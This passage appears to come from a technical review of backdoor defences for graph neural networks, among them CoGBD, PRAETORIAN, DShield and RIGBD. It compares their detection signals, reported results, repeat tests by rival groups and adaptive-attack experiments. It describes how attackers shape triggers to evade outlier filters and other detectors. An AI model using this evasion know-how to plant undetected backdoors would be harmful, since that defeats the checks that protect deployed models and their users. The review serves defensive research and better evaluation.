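CoGBD checks whether a node is similar to its neighbours, which DPGBA's own detector does not do. On OGB-arxiv, the average cosine similarity between a node and its neighbours was 0.83 for clean nodes but only 0.09 for DPGBA's trigger nodes, which still pass outlier detection.

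The victims also fit less well than clean nodes, partly because they have acquired strange neighbours:

| Nodes | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean nodes | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.320 | 0.835 |
| GTA victims | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.227 | 0.585 |
| UGBA victims | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.265 | 0.710 |
| DPGBA victims | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.272 | 0.525 |
| SPEAR victims | 0.121 | 0.089 | 0.310 | 0.085 |
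| DPGBA trigger nodes | 0.069 | 0.004 | −0.103 | 0.091 |

CoGBD does not use this similarity directly. It trains an autoencoder with two outputs, one that rebuilds the node's features and one that rebuilds the combined features of its neighbours. If $x_i$ and $m_i$ are the real values and $\hat x_i$ and $\hat m_i$ the rebuilt ones, the node's error is

$$e_i=\|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2+\alpha\|m_i-\hat m_i\|^2+\beta\|x_i-\hat m_i\|^2$$

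where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last term compares the node with the surroundings that the autoencoder expects. Take a trigger node with the single feature 0.9, whose neighbours average 0.2. If the autoencoder rebuilds these as 0.85 and 0.25, the first two errors are only 0.0025 each, but the last is $(0.9-0.25)^2$, or 0.42.

An ablation on OGB-arxiv supports this reading for DPGBA. Removing the last term raised DPGBA's success rate from 0.06% to 79.3%. Removing the neighbourhood term had nearly the same effect, while removing the node's own term made almost no difference. UGBA succeeded between 43% and 56% of the time when any one of the three terms was missing.

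### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* contains a theorem that, for any effective graph backdoor attack, victim nodes have lower expected similarity to their neighbours than clean nodes. If this were true in general, every effective attack would leave the sign that CoGBD looks for.

For attacks that add nodes, CoGBD's proof assumes without proof that the attack lowers the victim's similarity. For attacks that change features, it assumes that the direction which pushes a victim towards the target class points away from the victim's neighbourhood, and that the attacker has no reason to compensate elsewhere. An attacker who knows about CoGBD does have a reason to compensate, and UGBA already includes a similarity requirement in order to survive Prune.

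Two other steps are doubtful. First, the proof compares victims with themselves before the attack, but the theorem compares them with clean nodes in general. An attacker could choose victims that fit their neighbours unusually well, so that they still fit better than average after the attack weakens that fit. Second, in a clean-label attack the victims already belong to the target class, and in a homophilous graph so do many of their neighbours, so the direction towards the target class probably agrees with the neighbourhood.

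The proof also measures similarity by the inner product, which grows with the size of the features, whereas the table uses cosine similarity. For example, if a victim and its only neighbour both have the features (1, 0), their inner product is 1. Adding a trigger node with features (10, 2) changes the neighbours' average to (5.5, 1). The inner product rises to 5.5, so the victim fits better by the proof's measure, although the cosine similarity falls slightly, from 1 to 0.98.

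In all 28 comparisons that the researchers report, victims or trigger nodes had a lower average similarity than clean nodes. Some gaps are tiny, such as those for UGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv and SPEAR's victims on Flickr. The averages also don't show how much individual nodes vary. DPGBA's victims on Cora average 0.035 lower than clean nodes. If similarity followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups, a detector based on it alone would have an AUC of about 0.60.

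CoGBD still found all of SPEAR's victims on Flickr, where average similarity hardly differs. The other reconstruction errors must have reflected something that the theorem does not describe.

### CoGBD's cutoff and a sign that looks wrong

CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It treats the unlabelled ones as trigger nodes and cuts their edges, and it treats the labelled ones as victims. Most of the flagged nodes can be clean. On OGB-arxiv, for example, 3% is more than 4,000 nodes, but a SPEAR attack has only 565 victims.

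Some of the detection rates reported on Cora are too high for this 3% cutoff. Against DPGBA, CoGBD found 74% of 40 victims and 64% of 120 trigger nodes, about 107 nodes in total, but 3% of the whole graph, including its test nodes and the attacker's additions, is only 85 nodes. Those runs probably used a higher cutoff.

Since many flagged nodes are harmless, the training loss gives each node a weight that depends on how suspicious it is:

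$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i\in L}(1-s_i)^a\,\ell_i-\lambda\sum_{i\in S}s_i^{\,b}\,\ell_i,\qquad s_i=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{e_i-\mu_e}{\tau\,\sigma_e}\right)$$

$L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $S$ is the set of suspected victims, $\ell_i$ is the loss on the given label, and $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ are settings. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors. According to the accompanying text, a larger $s_i$ means a more suspicious node.

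The printed formula does the opposite. With $\tau=0.5$, a well-fitting node one standard deviation below the mean error gets $s_i=0.88$. If $a=1$, its label counts for 12% of its normal weight in training. A node three standard deviations above the mean gets $s_i=0.002$, so the model barely unlearns it. Without the minus sign, the values become 0.12 and 0.998, and both weights match the description in the text.

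The paper's introduction, however, describes the weights on suspected victims as "inversely related to their reconstruction errors", which agrees with the printed sign. The paper also reverses the effect of $\tau$, associating large values with sharper penalties when they make the function flatter. The minus sign is most likely a mistake, since the loss makes little sense with it, but anyone implementing CoGBD from the paper should check this line against working code.

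The weights themselves are useful. Without them, clean accuracy on OGB-arxiv was 1.8 to 4.6 percentage points lower, depending on the attack.

### CoGBD's results

The researchers tested CoGBD against four attacks on four graphs. The highest attack success rate was 7.3%, for SPEAR on PubMed, and the next highest was 2.9%. Clean accuracy never fell more than one point below an undefended model's. The researchers did not test clean-label attacks.

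One experiment suggests that unlearning was not always necessary. With a 1% cutoff on OGB-arxiv, CoGBD found all of UGBA's trigger nodes but none of its victims, so the unlearning loss had nothing to act on. The attack's success rate was still zero. Removing the triggers from the training graph was apparently enough here, though it was not in the remove-only tests of other defences.

An attack success rate of zero can also be misleading. When CoGBD trained a graph attention network (GAT), a type of graph neural network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, every attack on Flickr had a success rate of zero, and clean accuracy was 40.35% in all four cases. The identical accuracies suggest that the model was putting every node in the largest class.

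### PRAETORIAN: two signals

Yang and colleagues start from the premise that an attacker must overcome the influence of a victim's genuine neighbours. The attacker can do this with a few very influential trigger nodes or with several nodes that work together. PRAETORIAN has a score for each case.

**Internal correlation** measures how easily an autoencoder can rebuild a node whose features it cannot see. During training, the defender hides the features of 10% of the nodes at a time, and the autoencoder infers them from the surrounding graph. The score is

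$$S_{\text{int}}(i)=\frac{1}{\big(1-\cos(x_i,x_i')\big)^{3}}$$

where $x_i'$ is the rebuilt version. If $1-\cos$ is 0.1 the score is 1,000, and if it is 0.5 the score is 8.

PRAETORIAN treats high scores as suspicious because a trigger repeats. If many victims have similar groups of trigger nodes, its autoencoder learns to predict a missing node from the others in the group. The outlier filter OD does the opposite and flags nodes that are hard to rebuild, but its autoencoder receives the node's own features, which PRAETORIAN's does not. High predictability is compatible with CoGBD's finding that DPGBA's trigger nodes bear little resemblance to their neighbours, because a node can be predicted from neighbours it doesn't resemble if the same unusual combination occurs often enough.

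**External influence** measures how much a node affects its neighbours. The defender trains an ordinary classifier, hides one node's features and compares the neighbours' predictions before and after:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i)=\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(y_j,\bar y_j)+\mathrm{JS}(y_j,\bar y_j)\Big)$$

$N(i)$ is the set of neighbours, and $y_j$ and $\bar y_j$ are the predictions for neighbour $j$. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL with an upper limit.

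### Why one signal is not enough

Yang and colleagues ran PRAETORIAN with each signal alone. Each cell shows the share of victims found, followed by the attack's success rate after the defence.

| Attack and graph | Internal correlation only | External influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0%, 96.0% | 88.7%, 0.01% | 88.9%, 0% |
| GTA, Flickr | 39.1%, 60.0% | 71.5%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
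| UGBA, PubMed | 19.0%, 54.4% | 92.0%, 4.1% | 94.5%, 3.7% |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 91.0%, 0.2% | 0%, 99.1% | 91.0%, 0.05% |
| DPGBA, PubMed | 100%, 3.7% | 2.0%, 88.1% | 100%, 2.2% |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 86.6%, 0.02% | 0%, 92.7% | 86.6%, 0% |

External influence misses triggers whose nodes are redundant. On OGB-arxiv, DPGBA links all three trigger nodes to the victim, so hiding one leaves the other two in place and the prediction hardly changes. On Cora, where DPGBA uses a single link, external influence alone found 80% of the victims.

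Internal correlation misses triggers that have no pattern for the autoencoder to reconstruct. If a victim node is connected to only one trigger node, and that trigger node is not connected to the others, the autoencoder has little information for reconstructing the hidden features. Yang and colleagues say that SBA and GTA often produce such disconnected triggers on PubMed.

They also describe UGBA as an attack that calls for external influence. That is true on PubMed, but on OGB-arxiv only internal correlation worked against it. Which signal works depends on how the attack attaches its triggers to a given graph, so a defender cannot choose the right one just by knowing which attack was used.

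Yang and colleagues also argue mathematically that any trigger with real influence must act either through individual nodes or through nodes acting together. The two scores are proxies for these effects. Internal correlation measures how predictable a node's features are, but trigger nodes could have a strong joint effect without having predictable features. The mathematical result therefore does not guarantee that PRAETORIAN will detect every effective trigger.

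### From scores to suspects

PRAETORIAN combines the two scores in a weighted sum. It removes the edges between training nodes, so that high scores do not spread among clean ones, and then passes high scores along edges from trigger nodes to the labelled nodes they touch. Next, it sorts the labelled nodes by score and finds the largest gap among the top 10%. If those scores are 9.1, 8.8, 8.5, 2.1 and 1.9, the largest gap comes after the third node, so the first three nodes are the initial suspects.

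Sorted scores always have a largest gap, even on a clean graph, so PRAETORIAN first tests whether the scores form two separate groups and flags nothing if they do not. It also requires at least five suspects with the same label, which removes false alarms that arise by chance but would miss an attack with only four victims. When only one label qualifies, PRAETORIAN treats it as the target class and extends the list of suspects downwards until three nodes in a row have other labels. When several labels qualify, it treats each as a separate target. It then searches around the suspects for trigger nodes with scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring suspect's.

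The final model trains normally on a graph without the suspects and, at the same time, learns on the original graph not to put either victims or trigger nodes in the target class:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{v\in\text{rest}}\ell\big(f(v),y_v\big)-\sum_{v\in\text{suspects}}\ell\big(f(v),t\big)$$

About 98.5% of the nodes that PRAETORIAN identified as victims were victims. Across 16 combinations of attack and graph, the highest attack success rate after the defence was 3.7%, for UGBA on PubMed. Clean accuracy averaged 0.62 percentage points below that of a model trained on a clean graph. The drop was much larger for GTA on Cora, from 83.6% on the clean graph to 76.9%. The undefended model had an accuracy of 75.9%, so the triggers account for most of that loss, not the defence.

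### DShield: when a label does not fit

*DShield*, which Yu, Ma and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, covers both attacks that give poisoned nodes false labels and attacks that leave their labels correct. It compares nodes that share a label and uses a different sign to detect each kind of attack.

When the attacker falsifies labels, a victim's content does not match its class. The defender trains one model with the labels and another without them. The second model learns by self-supervision: it sees two randomly altered copies of the graph and learns to recognise the same node in both, while also rebuilding the node's features. For each pair of nodes with the same label, DShield computes

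$$D_s=\max\big(D_{\text{without labels}}-D_{\text{with labels}},\,0\big)$$

where each $D$ is the distance between the two nodes in that model's internal representation. Suppose an attacker labels a paper on databases "vision". Trained with the label and the trigger, the first model places it at a distance of 2 from a genuine vision paper. The other model, which never saw the label, places it at 9. The difference is 7, while two genuine vision papers might be 3 apart in one model and 4 in the other.

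This sign disappears in clean-label attacks, where the labels are correct, but the model still relies too heavily on the features that the attacker altered. DShield calculates which features push the model towards each node's given label, and keeps only those. The model classifies genuine database papers by varied combinations of words, whereas the poisoned ones share the same few altered features and so form a separate group. UMAP, a dimension-reduction method, shortens the long feature lists before DShield measures the distances.

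DShield merges the two sets of distances, giving more weight to the set that varies more. In each class, a clustering algorithm then looks for one dense group containing more than half of the members and treats the rest as possibly poisoned.

Every class has some candidates, so DShield has to find the target class. It trains another model to do well on the main groups and badly on the candidates, and gives each class a score $s_y$ for how far its candidates lie from its main group. A class becomes a suspected target if its score is an outlier:

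$$\frac{|s_y-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{\mathrm{median}\big(|s-\mathrm{median}(s)|\big)}>\beta$$

The paper prints this inequality the other way round, which would select the most typical classes. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues report that a very large $\beta$ leaves no outliers, which supports the version given here. The rule is fragile with only three classes, as on PubMed. Scores of 1, 2 and 9 give the last class a ratio of 7, but scores of 1, 5 and 9 give both extremes a ratio of 1.

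The final loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}-\gamma\log\mathcal{L}_{\text{poisoned}}$$

The logarithm means that the reward for misclassifying poisoned nodes grows slowly once their loss is already high.

### DShield's results

Yu and colleagues count only victims outside the target class. The table gives success rates without a defence, then with DShield.

| Attack | Labels | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
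|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA | False | 97.5% → 1.3% | 93.3% → 2.2% | 94.8% → 3.5% | 99.4% → 0% |
| SBA | False | 53.1% → 1.3% | 62.8% → 35.9% | 98.9% → 0% | 84.8% → 0% |
| GB-FGSM (one trigger node) | False | 97.3% → 2.5% | 99.7% → 0.7% | 100% → 0% | 82.9% → 35.7% |
| TRAP (trigger shaped for each victim) | False | 19.9% → 13.4% | 48.3% → 45.8% | 19.4% → 5.6% | 6.9% → 0.4% |
| GCBA (altered features) | Correct | 81.7% → 1.1% | 78.9% → 1.9% | 60.5% → 1.7% | 26.8% → 0% |
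| PerCBA (altered features) | Correct | 84.9% → 3.4% | 100% → 8.1% | 7.1% → 0.04% | 18.1% → 0% |

DShield stopped the clean-label attacks on Cora and PubMed, where those attacks were strong. Prune raised GCBA's success rate to more than 99% on both graphs. DShield lowered clean accuracy by up to 3.6 points.

The high attack success rates on PubMed may not all be failures of detection. Yu and colleagues also trained models on graphs without triggers and then attached triggers to test nodes. Three combinations of attacks still succeeded about 38% to 40% of the time on PubMed, compared with about 8% on Cora. The triggers therefore seem to have a large direct effect on predictions on PubMed, and the rates of 35.9% for SBA and 45.8% for TRAP are close to what a clean model might show.

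An ablation confirms that the two signs are needed against different attacks. Without the self-supervised model's feature-reconstruction loss, UGBA succeeded 63.8% of the time on Cora and GCBA 0.3%. Without UMAP, UGBA succeeded 0.1% of the time and GCBA 74.5%.

DShield's main assumption is that poisoned nodes make up less than half of each class's labelled nodes. On Cora, where an average class has only 30-odd labelled nodes, Yu and colleagues used 10 poisoned nodes and tested up to 30. The 40 poisoned nodes in Zhang and colleagues' experiments could outnumber the genuine members of the target class, and DShield would then treat the poisoned group as the normal one.

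DPGBA may also shrink the difference that DShield measures. The model trained without labels still receives the trigger nodes as input, because they are part of the graph. If they resemble typical neighbours of the target class, they may draw the victim towards that class even without the false label.

### Masks and repairs

*MADE* (Lin, Li and Wang, 2024) defends models that classify whole graphs. It combines unlearning with learned masks that reduce the weight of suspicious edges and preserve the clean part of each graph. This suits small graphs such as molecules, where deleting a whole sample to remove a trigger of a few nodes would also discard a lot of good data.

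Unlearning can also repair a model that has already been trained. The defender continues training the model, penalising it for assigning suspected victims to the target class. This is faster than training from scratch, but it still requires some triggered examples or good imitations of them. The image experiments on repaired models leave open whether such a repair removes any triggers besides the one it targets.

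### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

The defences above are not guaranteed to work against a new kind of trigger. Randomised smoothing offers such a guarantee, within narrow limits. The defender makes many copies of the graph, deletes edges at random in each, and takes the model's most common prediction across the copies as the final answer. RIGBD deletes edges in the same way, but uses the deletions to find victims.

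Suppose each copy loses any given edge with probability $\beta$, and $r$ edges join the trigger to the rest of the graph. A share $\beta^r$ of the copies will lose all of them, and in those copies the trigger has no effect. At worst, every other copy votes for the target class. Let $p_A$ be the share of votes that the correct class would get without a trigger, and $p_B$ the share for the target class. The correct class is certain to win if

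$$\beta^r p_A>\beta^r p_B+(1-\beta^r),\quad\text{that is,}\quad p_A-p_B>\beta^{-r}-1$$

| Drop rate | Lead needed against 1 trigger edge | 2 edges | 3 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 0.8 | 25 points | 56 points | 95 points |
| 0.9 | 11 points | 23 points | 37 points |

The guarantee holds no matter how ordinary the trigger nodes look, even if the model contains a backdoor, because the calculation assumes that the trigger works whenever it is present. It applies to one fixed model and a limited number of edges added at test time. It does not rule out that training on poisoned data harmed the model.

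Extending this method to training would require training many models on randomly thinned graphs and combining their predictions by vote. With ten victims, one trigger edge each and a drop rate of 0.9, only 35% of the training graphs would be free of trigger edges, which is too few for any guarantee. Every training graph would also still contain the false labels.

High drop rates are costly because they remove genuine evidence as well. Zhang and colleagues measured the following against DPGBA:

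| Graph | ASR, drop rate 0.5 | ASR, drop rate 0.8 | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, drop rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 51.3% | 35.8% | 83.3% | 66.3% |
| PubMed | 48.8% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| OGB-arxiv | 41.2% | 23.4% | 65.7% | 54.5% |

The rates near 50% at a drop rate of 0.5 are roughly what we would expect if a single trigger edge survived in half of the copies. Accuracy on PubMed did not fall, perhaps because a paper's own features already predict its class fairly well.

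SPEAR's trigger is present in every copy of the graph, however many edges the defender deletes. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* found that the attack still succeeded between 83% and 97% of the time at a drop rate of 0.5.

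## Repeat tests by other groups and tests with adaptive attackers

Most published figures for graph defences come from the researchers who designed the defences. Other groups have since tested two of these defences, RIGBD and the outlier filter OD, against the same attacks on the same graphs, and in several cases got very different results.

### RIGBD in three papers

Zhang and colleagues, who developed RIGBD, found that the DPGBA attack succeeded against it 0.01% of the time on Cora. The rate was 12.40% in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, which introduced CoGBD, and 75.48% in the test by Yang and colleagues, who developed PRAETORIAN. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) under RIGBD, with the number of victims in brackets.

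| Attack and graph | Zhang and colleagues | *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA, Cora | 0.01% (40) | 12.40% (40) | 75.48% (10) |
| DPGBA, PubMed | 0.03% (160) | 1.61% (160) | 95.88% (40) |
| DPGBA, Flickr | 0% (160) | 9.81% (160) | 85.66% (160) |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0% (565) | 0.02% (565) | 61.48% (565) |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01% (565) | 0% (565) | 94.64% (565) |
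| UGBA, Cora | 0.01% (40) | 13.21% (40) | 92.53% (10) |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01% (565) | 0% (565) | 0% (565) |

The best-documented difference is the number of victims on Cora and PubMed, where Yang and colleagues used a quarter as many as the other two groups. They also report that RIGBD is sensitive to the settings. Against UGBA, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.44% with 40 victims and a "pruning threshold" of 0.5 to 92.44% with 10 victims and a threshold of 0.1. Both settings changed at once, so the result does not show which one mattered.

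The paper does not define the threshold, but 0.5 is also RIGBD's usual rate for dropping edges. If the threshold is that rate, lowering it to 0.1 would itself weaken the defence. For a trigger attached by three edges, the chance that one round drops all three would fall from 12.5% to 0.1%.

All three groups used the same number of victims on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, so that number cannot explain the gaps there. Yang and colleagues suggest that a trigger attached by several edges stays connected when RIGBD drops some of those edges. This may apply to DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, which used three edges in their tests. It does not fit GTA on the same graph, because they say that GTA's triggers act through a single node. Their explanation is also inconsistent, because they first describe RIGBD as weak against small attacks and then give a reason it would fail against large ones.

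RIGBD lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points in Yang and colleagues' tests on PubMed, but changed it by less than 1.5 points in Zhang and colleagues' tests. RIGBD was therefore changing the model in the repeat test, but apparently in the wrong way. It may have picked the wrong target class and then trained the model to avoid a class that no one had attacked.

An error of this kind would make each run succeed or fail outright, and the Cora result fits that pattern. The 75.48% is exactly four-fifths of 94.35%, the ASR without a defence in the same test. With five runs, we would expect this average if RIGBD stopped the attack once and did nothing the other four times. The match could be a coincidence, and the paper prints only the averages.

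Tuning is another possible cause. Yang and colleagues chose the settings of every older defence on validation data, without using any information about the test triggers. But validation data without triggers cannot show which settings lower the ASR, so this may have favoured settings for their clean accuracy alone. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* lists ranges for four of CoGBD's settings, which allow 8,910 combinations, and describes no similar search for RIGBD. The choice of model is a less likely cause, because all three papers name a two-layer graph convolutional network as the final classifier.

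### Outlier detection in four papers

OD deletes the nodes that an autoencoder rebuilds worst. Zhang and Dai found that it stopped GTA completely on all four graphs, but two later papers disagree about Cora and PubMed. The table gives the ASR under OD.

| Attack and graph | Zhang and Dai | Zhang and colleagues | *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Cora | 0% | 0.04% | 59.56% | 98.49% |
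| GTA, PubMed | 0% | 0.03% | 40.00% | 94.85% |
| GTA, Flickr | 0% | 2.12% | 0% | 0% |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| DPGBA, Cora | 93.9% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 92.4% | 93.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |

The first and last columns are the most useful to compare, because both groups poisoned 10 nodes on Cora with at most three trigger nodes each. Zhang and Dai also ran OD at test time, when it can remove triggers before the model uses them, but Yang and colleagues did not. This difference is the most likely reason for the gap between 0% and 98.49%, but this is an inference, because neither group ran OD both ways on the same poisoned graph.

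OD also brought the ASR to zero on Flickr and OGB-arxiv when it ran only in training. But on OGB-arxiv, clean accuracy under OD fell from 62.7% to 38.9%. Zhang and colleagues measured 65.2% in the same situation. The test graph in Yang and colleagues' experiment still contained GTA's extreme triggers, which may have caused the model to assign many nodes to wrong classes other than the target. An ASR of zero then makes the defence look successful even though the model misclassifies most untriggered nodes.

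Across all four graphs and all four papers, DPGBA succeeded between 90.1% and 99.6% of the time under OD. The finding that an attacker can train triggers to pass this filter has therefore held up in tests by two other groups.

Research groups disagree about whether Prune, which cuts edges between dissimilar nodes, stops DPGBA. On OGB-arxiv, the attack success rate under Prune was 90.5% in Zhang and colleagues' test and 90.9% in Yang and colleagues' test, but only 0.16% in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*. Ding and colleagues measured 0%. The groups may have used different versions of DPGBA, since Zhang and Dai also describe one that makes trigger nodes similar to their victims. None of the papers confirms this explanation.

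### The testers' interests

Both repeat tests of RIGBD come from researchers proposing a rival defence, which looks better if RIGBD does badly. The original test had a conflict of interest too, because four of RIGBD's developers had also created DPGBA. Such conflicts can affect results even when researchers act in good faith, because they usually spend more time on their own method and are quicker to notice when something has gone wrong with it.

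Defences did not always do worse in the repeat tests, though. GNNGuard, an older method that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, did much better. On PubMed, UGBA's ASR against GNNGuard was 98.97% in Zhang and colleagues' test, 19.95% in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* and 8.26% in Yang and colleagues' test. The first two tests used the same number of victims. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, GNNGuard even had a lower average ASR than RIGBD, at 35.05% against 55.40%.

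Neither the CoGBD paper nor the PRAETORIAN paper tests the other's defence, so these papers don't provide this kind of comparison for either one. The low attack success rates reported with each defence are therefore supported only by its own paper's tests, as RIGBD's were before other groups tested it.

### PRAETORIAN against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Yang and colleagues tested PRAETORIAN in five adaptive settings, four of which are covered in the table.

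| Setting | ASR, no defence | ASR, PRAETORIAN | Clean accuracy, no defence → PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger node, correct labels (DPGBA) | 53.7% | 18.1% | 82.8% → 83.1% |
| One trigger node, correct labels (UGBA) | 92.2% | 6.8% | 81.5% → 82.9% |
| One trigger node, correct labels (both combined) | 21.6% | 13.9% | 83.3% → 83.6% |
| Attacker knows part of the defence | 72.3% | 3.0% | 80.4% → 83.2% |
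| Attacker knows the whole defence | 98.1% | 0% | 71.6% → 68.1% |
| Triggers weaker in training than in testing | 85.3% | 0% | 81.6% → 82.4% |
| Several target classes (DPGBA) | 90.4% | 0% | 81.8% → 82.9% |
| Several target classes (UGBA) | 96.0% | 2.2% | 81.8% → 82.9% |

The highest ASR under PRAETORIAN in the table is 18.1%, from a one-node clean-label attack with 10 victims. PRAETORIAN found only 28% of those victims. It found even fewer, 20%, when the attack combined the aims of UGBA and DPGBA, and it removed only about a third of that attack's success. The combined attack's ASR stayed below 18.1% mainly because the attack was weak even without the defence. These attacks were easier to detect when they had more victims, and with 160 victims PRAETORIAN reduced the ASR of all three attacks to less than 1%.

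When the attacker knew the whole defence, no triggered node was classified as the target class, so the attack failed by the usual measure. But clean accuracy was only 68.1%, compared with about 84% for a model trained and tested on clean data. An attacker who wanted to lower accuracy, rather than force nodes into a chosen class, would have succeeded.

The fifth setting, random disruption, adds noise to the triggers. On Cora, the ASR under PRAETORIAN stayed at about 20% or lower with up to 40 victims. Attacks with an ASR above 80% needed at least 80 victims or very large triggers, and on average they lowered clean accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to choose between a low success rate and a noticeable loss of accuracy.

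Their PubMed results support this conclusion less well. An ASR of 80% came with an average loss of "at least 2%" in clean accuracy, which a developer could easily overlook. The attack was unusually large, with 640 victims in one example instead of the 40 in the main tests. Yang and colleagues argue that counting each node's links would expose it, but they give no results for this check.

### Why developers' own attacks are weak evidence

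A defence that stops one attack may still fail against another, and real attackers can keep trying and use whatever works best. The highest ASR that developers find, such as the 18.1% for one-node attacks, is therefore closer to a minimum for what an attacker can achieve than to a maximum.

Developers know their defence well, which helps them find weaknesses, but they tend to test the ones they have thought of and have little reason to continue once their attacks fail. A poorly optimised attack produces the same low ASR as a strong defence. When the attacker knew all of PRAETORIAN, two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped initial detection, and the defence succeeded because it found the third. The experiment cannot show whether a better search would have hidden that node too.

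Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not cover every adaptive strategy. They found no public code for existing clean-label attacks such as CGBA, so they built their own, and PRAETORIAN's performance against the existing attacks is unknown.

Good results in developers' own tests are weak evidence that a defence will stop other attacks. Two earlier defences, activation clustering and RIGBD, did well in such tests and then failed against attacks that the tests did not include.

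### A survey of 183 defence papers

Weak testing is common across research on backdoor defences. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), reviewed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Gorka Abad also led the 2026 work on backdoor regions.

They found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used the much larger ImageNet-1K. Most papers relied on old attacks with visible triggers and wrong labels, and none of the five most common attacks was introduced after 2021. Only nine papers measured how stealthy the attacks were. Only about 48% of the papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported clean accuracy. Few papers gave running times.

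About 58% of the surveyed papers considered an adaptive attacker. This contradicts the claim in the survey's introduction that researchers "almost never" test against attackers who know the defence. The 58% figure comes from the paper-by-paper count and is more reliable, but it does not measure how strong the adaptive attacks were.

Abad and colleagues also ran their own experiments, testing 16 defences against five attacks on four types of network and three image datasets. Excluding two of the defences, the 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. Results depended heavily on the dataset. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which filters data before training, kept the ASR at or below about 1% while preserving clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. The other defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes,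 Metasift stopped the hardest triggers only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits.

The spectral signatures defence often preserved accuracy on clean data but left the attack success rate high. One clustering method failed even against BadNets, an easy attack, which still succeeded 93.8% of the time. Developers therefore cannot assume that a defence that handles difficult triggers will also handle simple ones.

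These experiments did not include graphs, so they cannot settle the disagreements about RIGBD and OD. Many of the results are also averages over several attacks or networks, which can hide a failure in one combination of attack and network.

### A sounder test

A fair comparison would start from the same poisoned graphs. Each group trains its own trigger generator, so two tests of DPGBA with 565 victims may use different features and numbers of edges. One group could publish poisoned graphs at several attack budgets, such as 10, 40 and 160 victims on Cora. Testers should also change one setting at a time. Four runs of RIGBD, with 10 or 40 victims and a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, would help show which change caused the jump from 0.44% to 92.44%.

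Testers should run each filter twice, once in training only and once in both training and testing. When a filter strips a trigger from a test node, they should record the model's prediction rather than assume the attack failed.

As controls, testers also need to measure the triggers' direct influence on a model trained on clean data and, as Abad and colleagues recommend, to run the defence on data with no poison. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports the second control for CoGBD and found that clean accuracy changed by between −0.84 and +0.26 points.

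Abad and colleagues also ask researchers to report how a defence's running time compares with that of an undefended model on the same hardware. PRAETORIAN took about 27 minutes on OGB-arxiv, nearly all of it spent scoring nodes. That may be acceptable for a graph that rarely changes but not for a payment network that needs constant updates.

Adaptive attacks should come from a separate team that has the defence's code and enough time to study it. Both sides should agree beforehand on the number of victims and on how far the attack may lower clean accuracy. The team should report its most successful attack, because an average over many weak attempts would make the defence look safer than it is. It should also report attacks that damage clean accuracy without reaching the target class.

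Researchers should publish the result of every run. The main tables in the three papers that test RIGBD give averages of five runs with no measure of spread. An average attack success rate (ASR) of 20% could come from a modest weakness in every run or from the defence failing completely in one. For example, in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, SPEAR's ASR on Flickr was exactly 20% under anti-backdoor learning and 100% without a defence, which is consistent with the defence failing completely in one run of five.

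Even five successes in five runs rule out only failure rates above about 45% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the runs are independent. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% would take 59 successful runs in a row. Averages can also vary considerably within a single paper. Three experiments in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* used UGBA on OGB-arxiv with 565 victims and three trigger nodes each, and CoGBD found 91% of the victims in one, 66% in another and 90% in the third.
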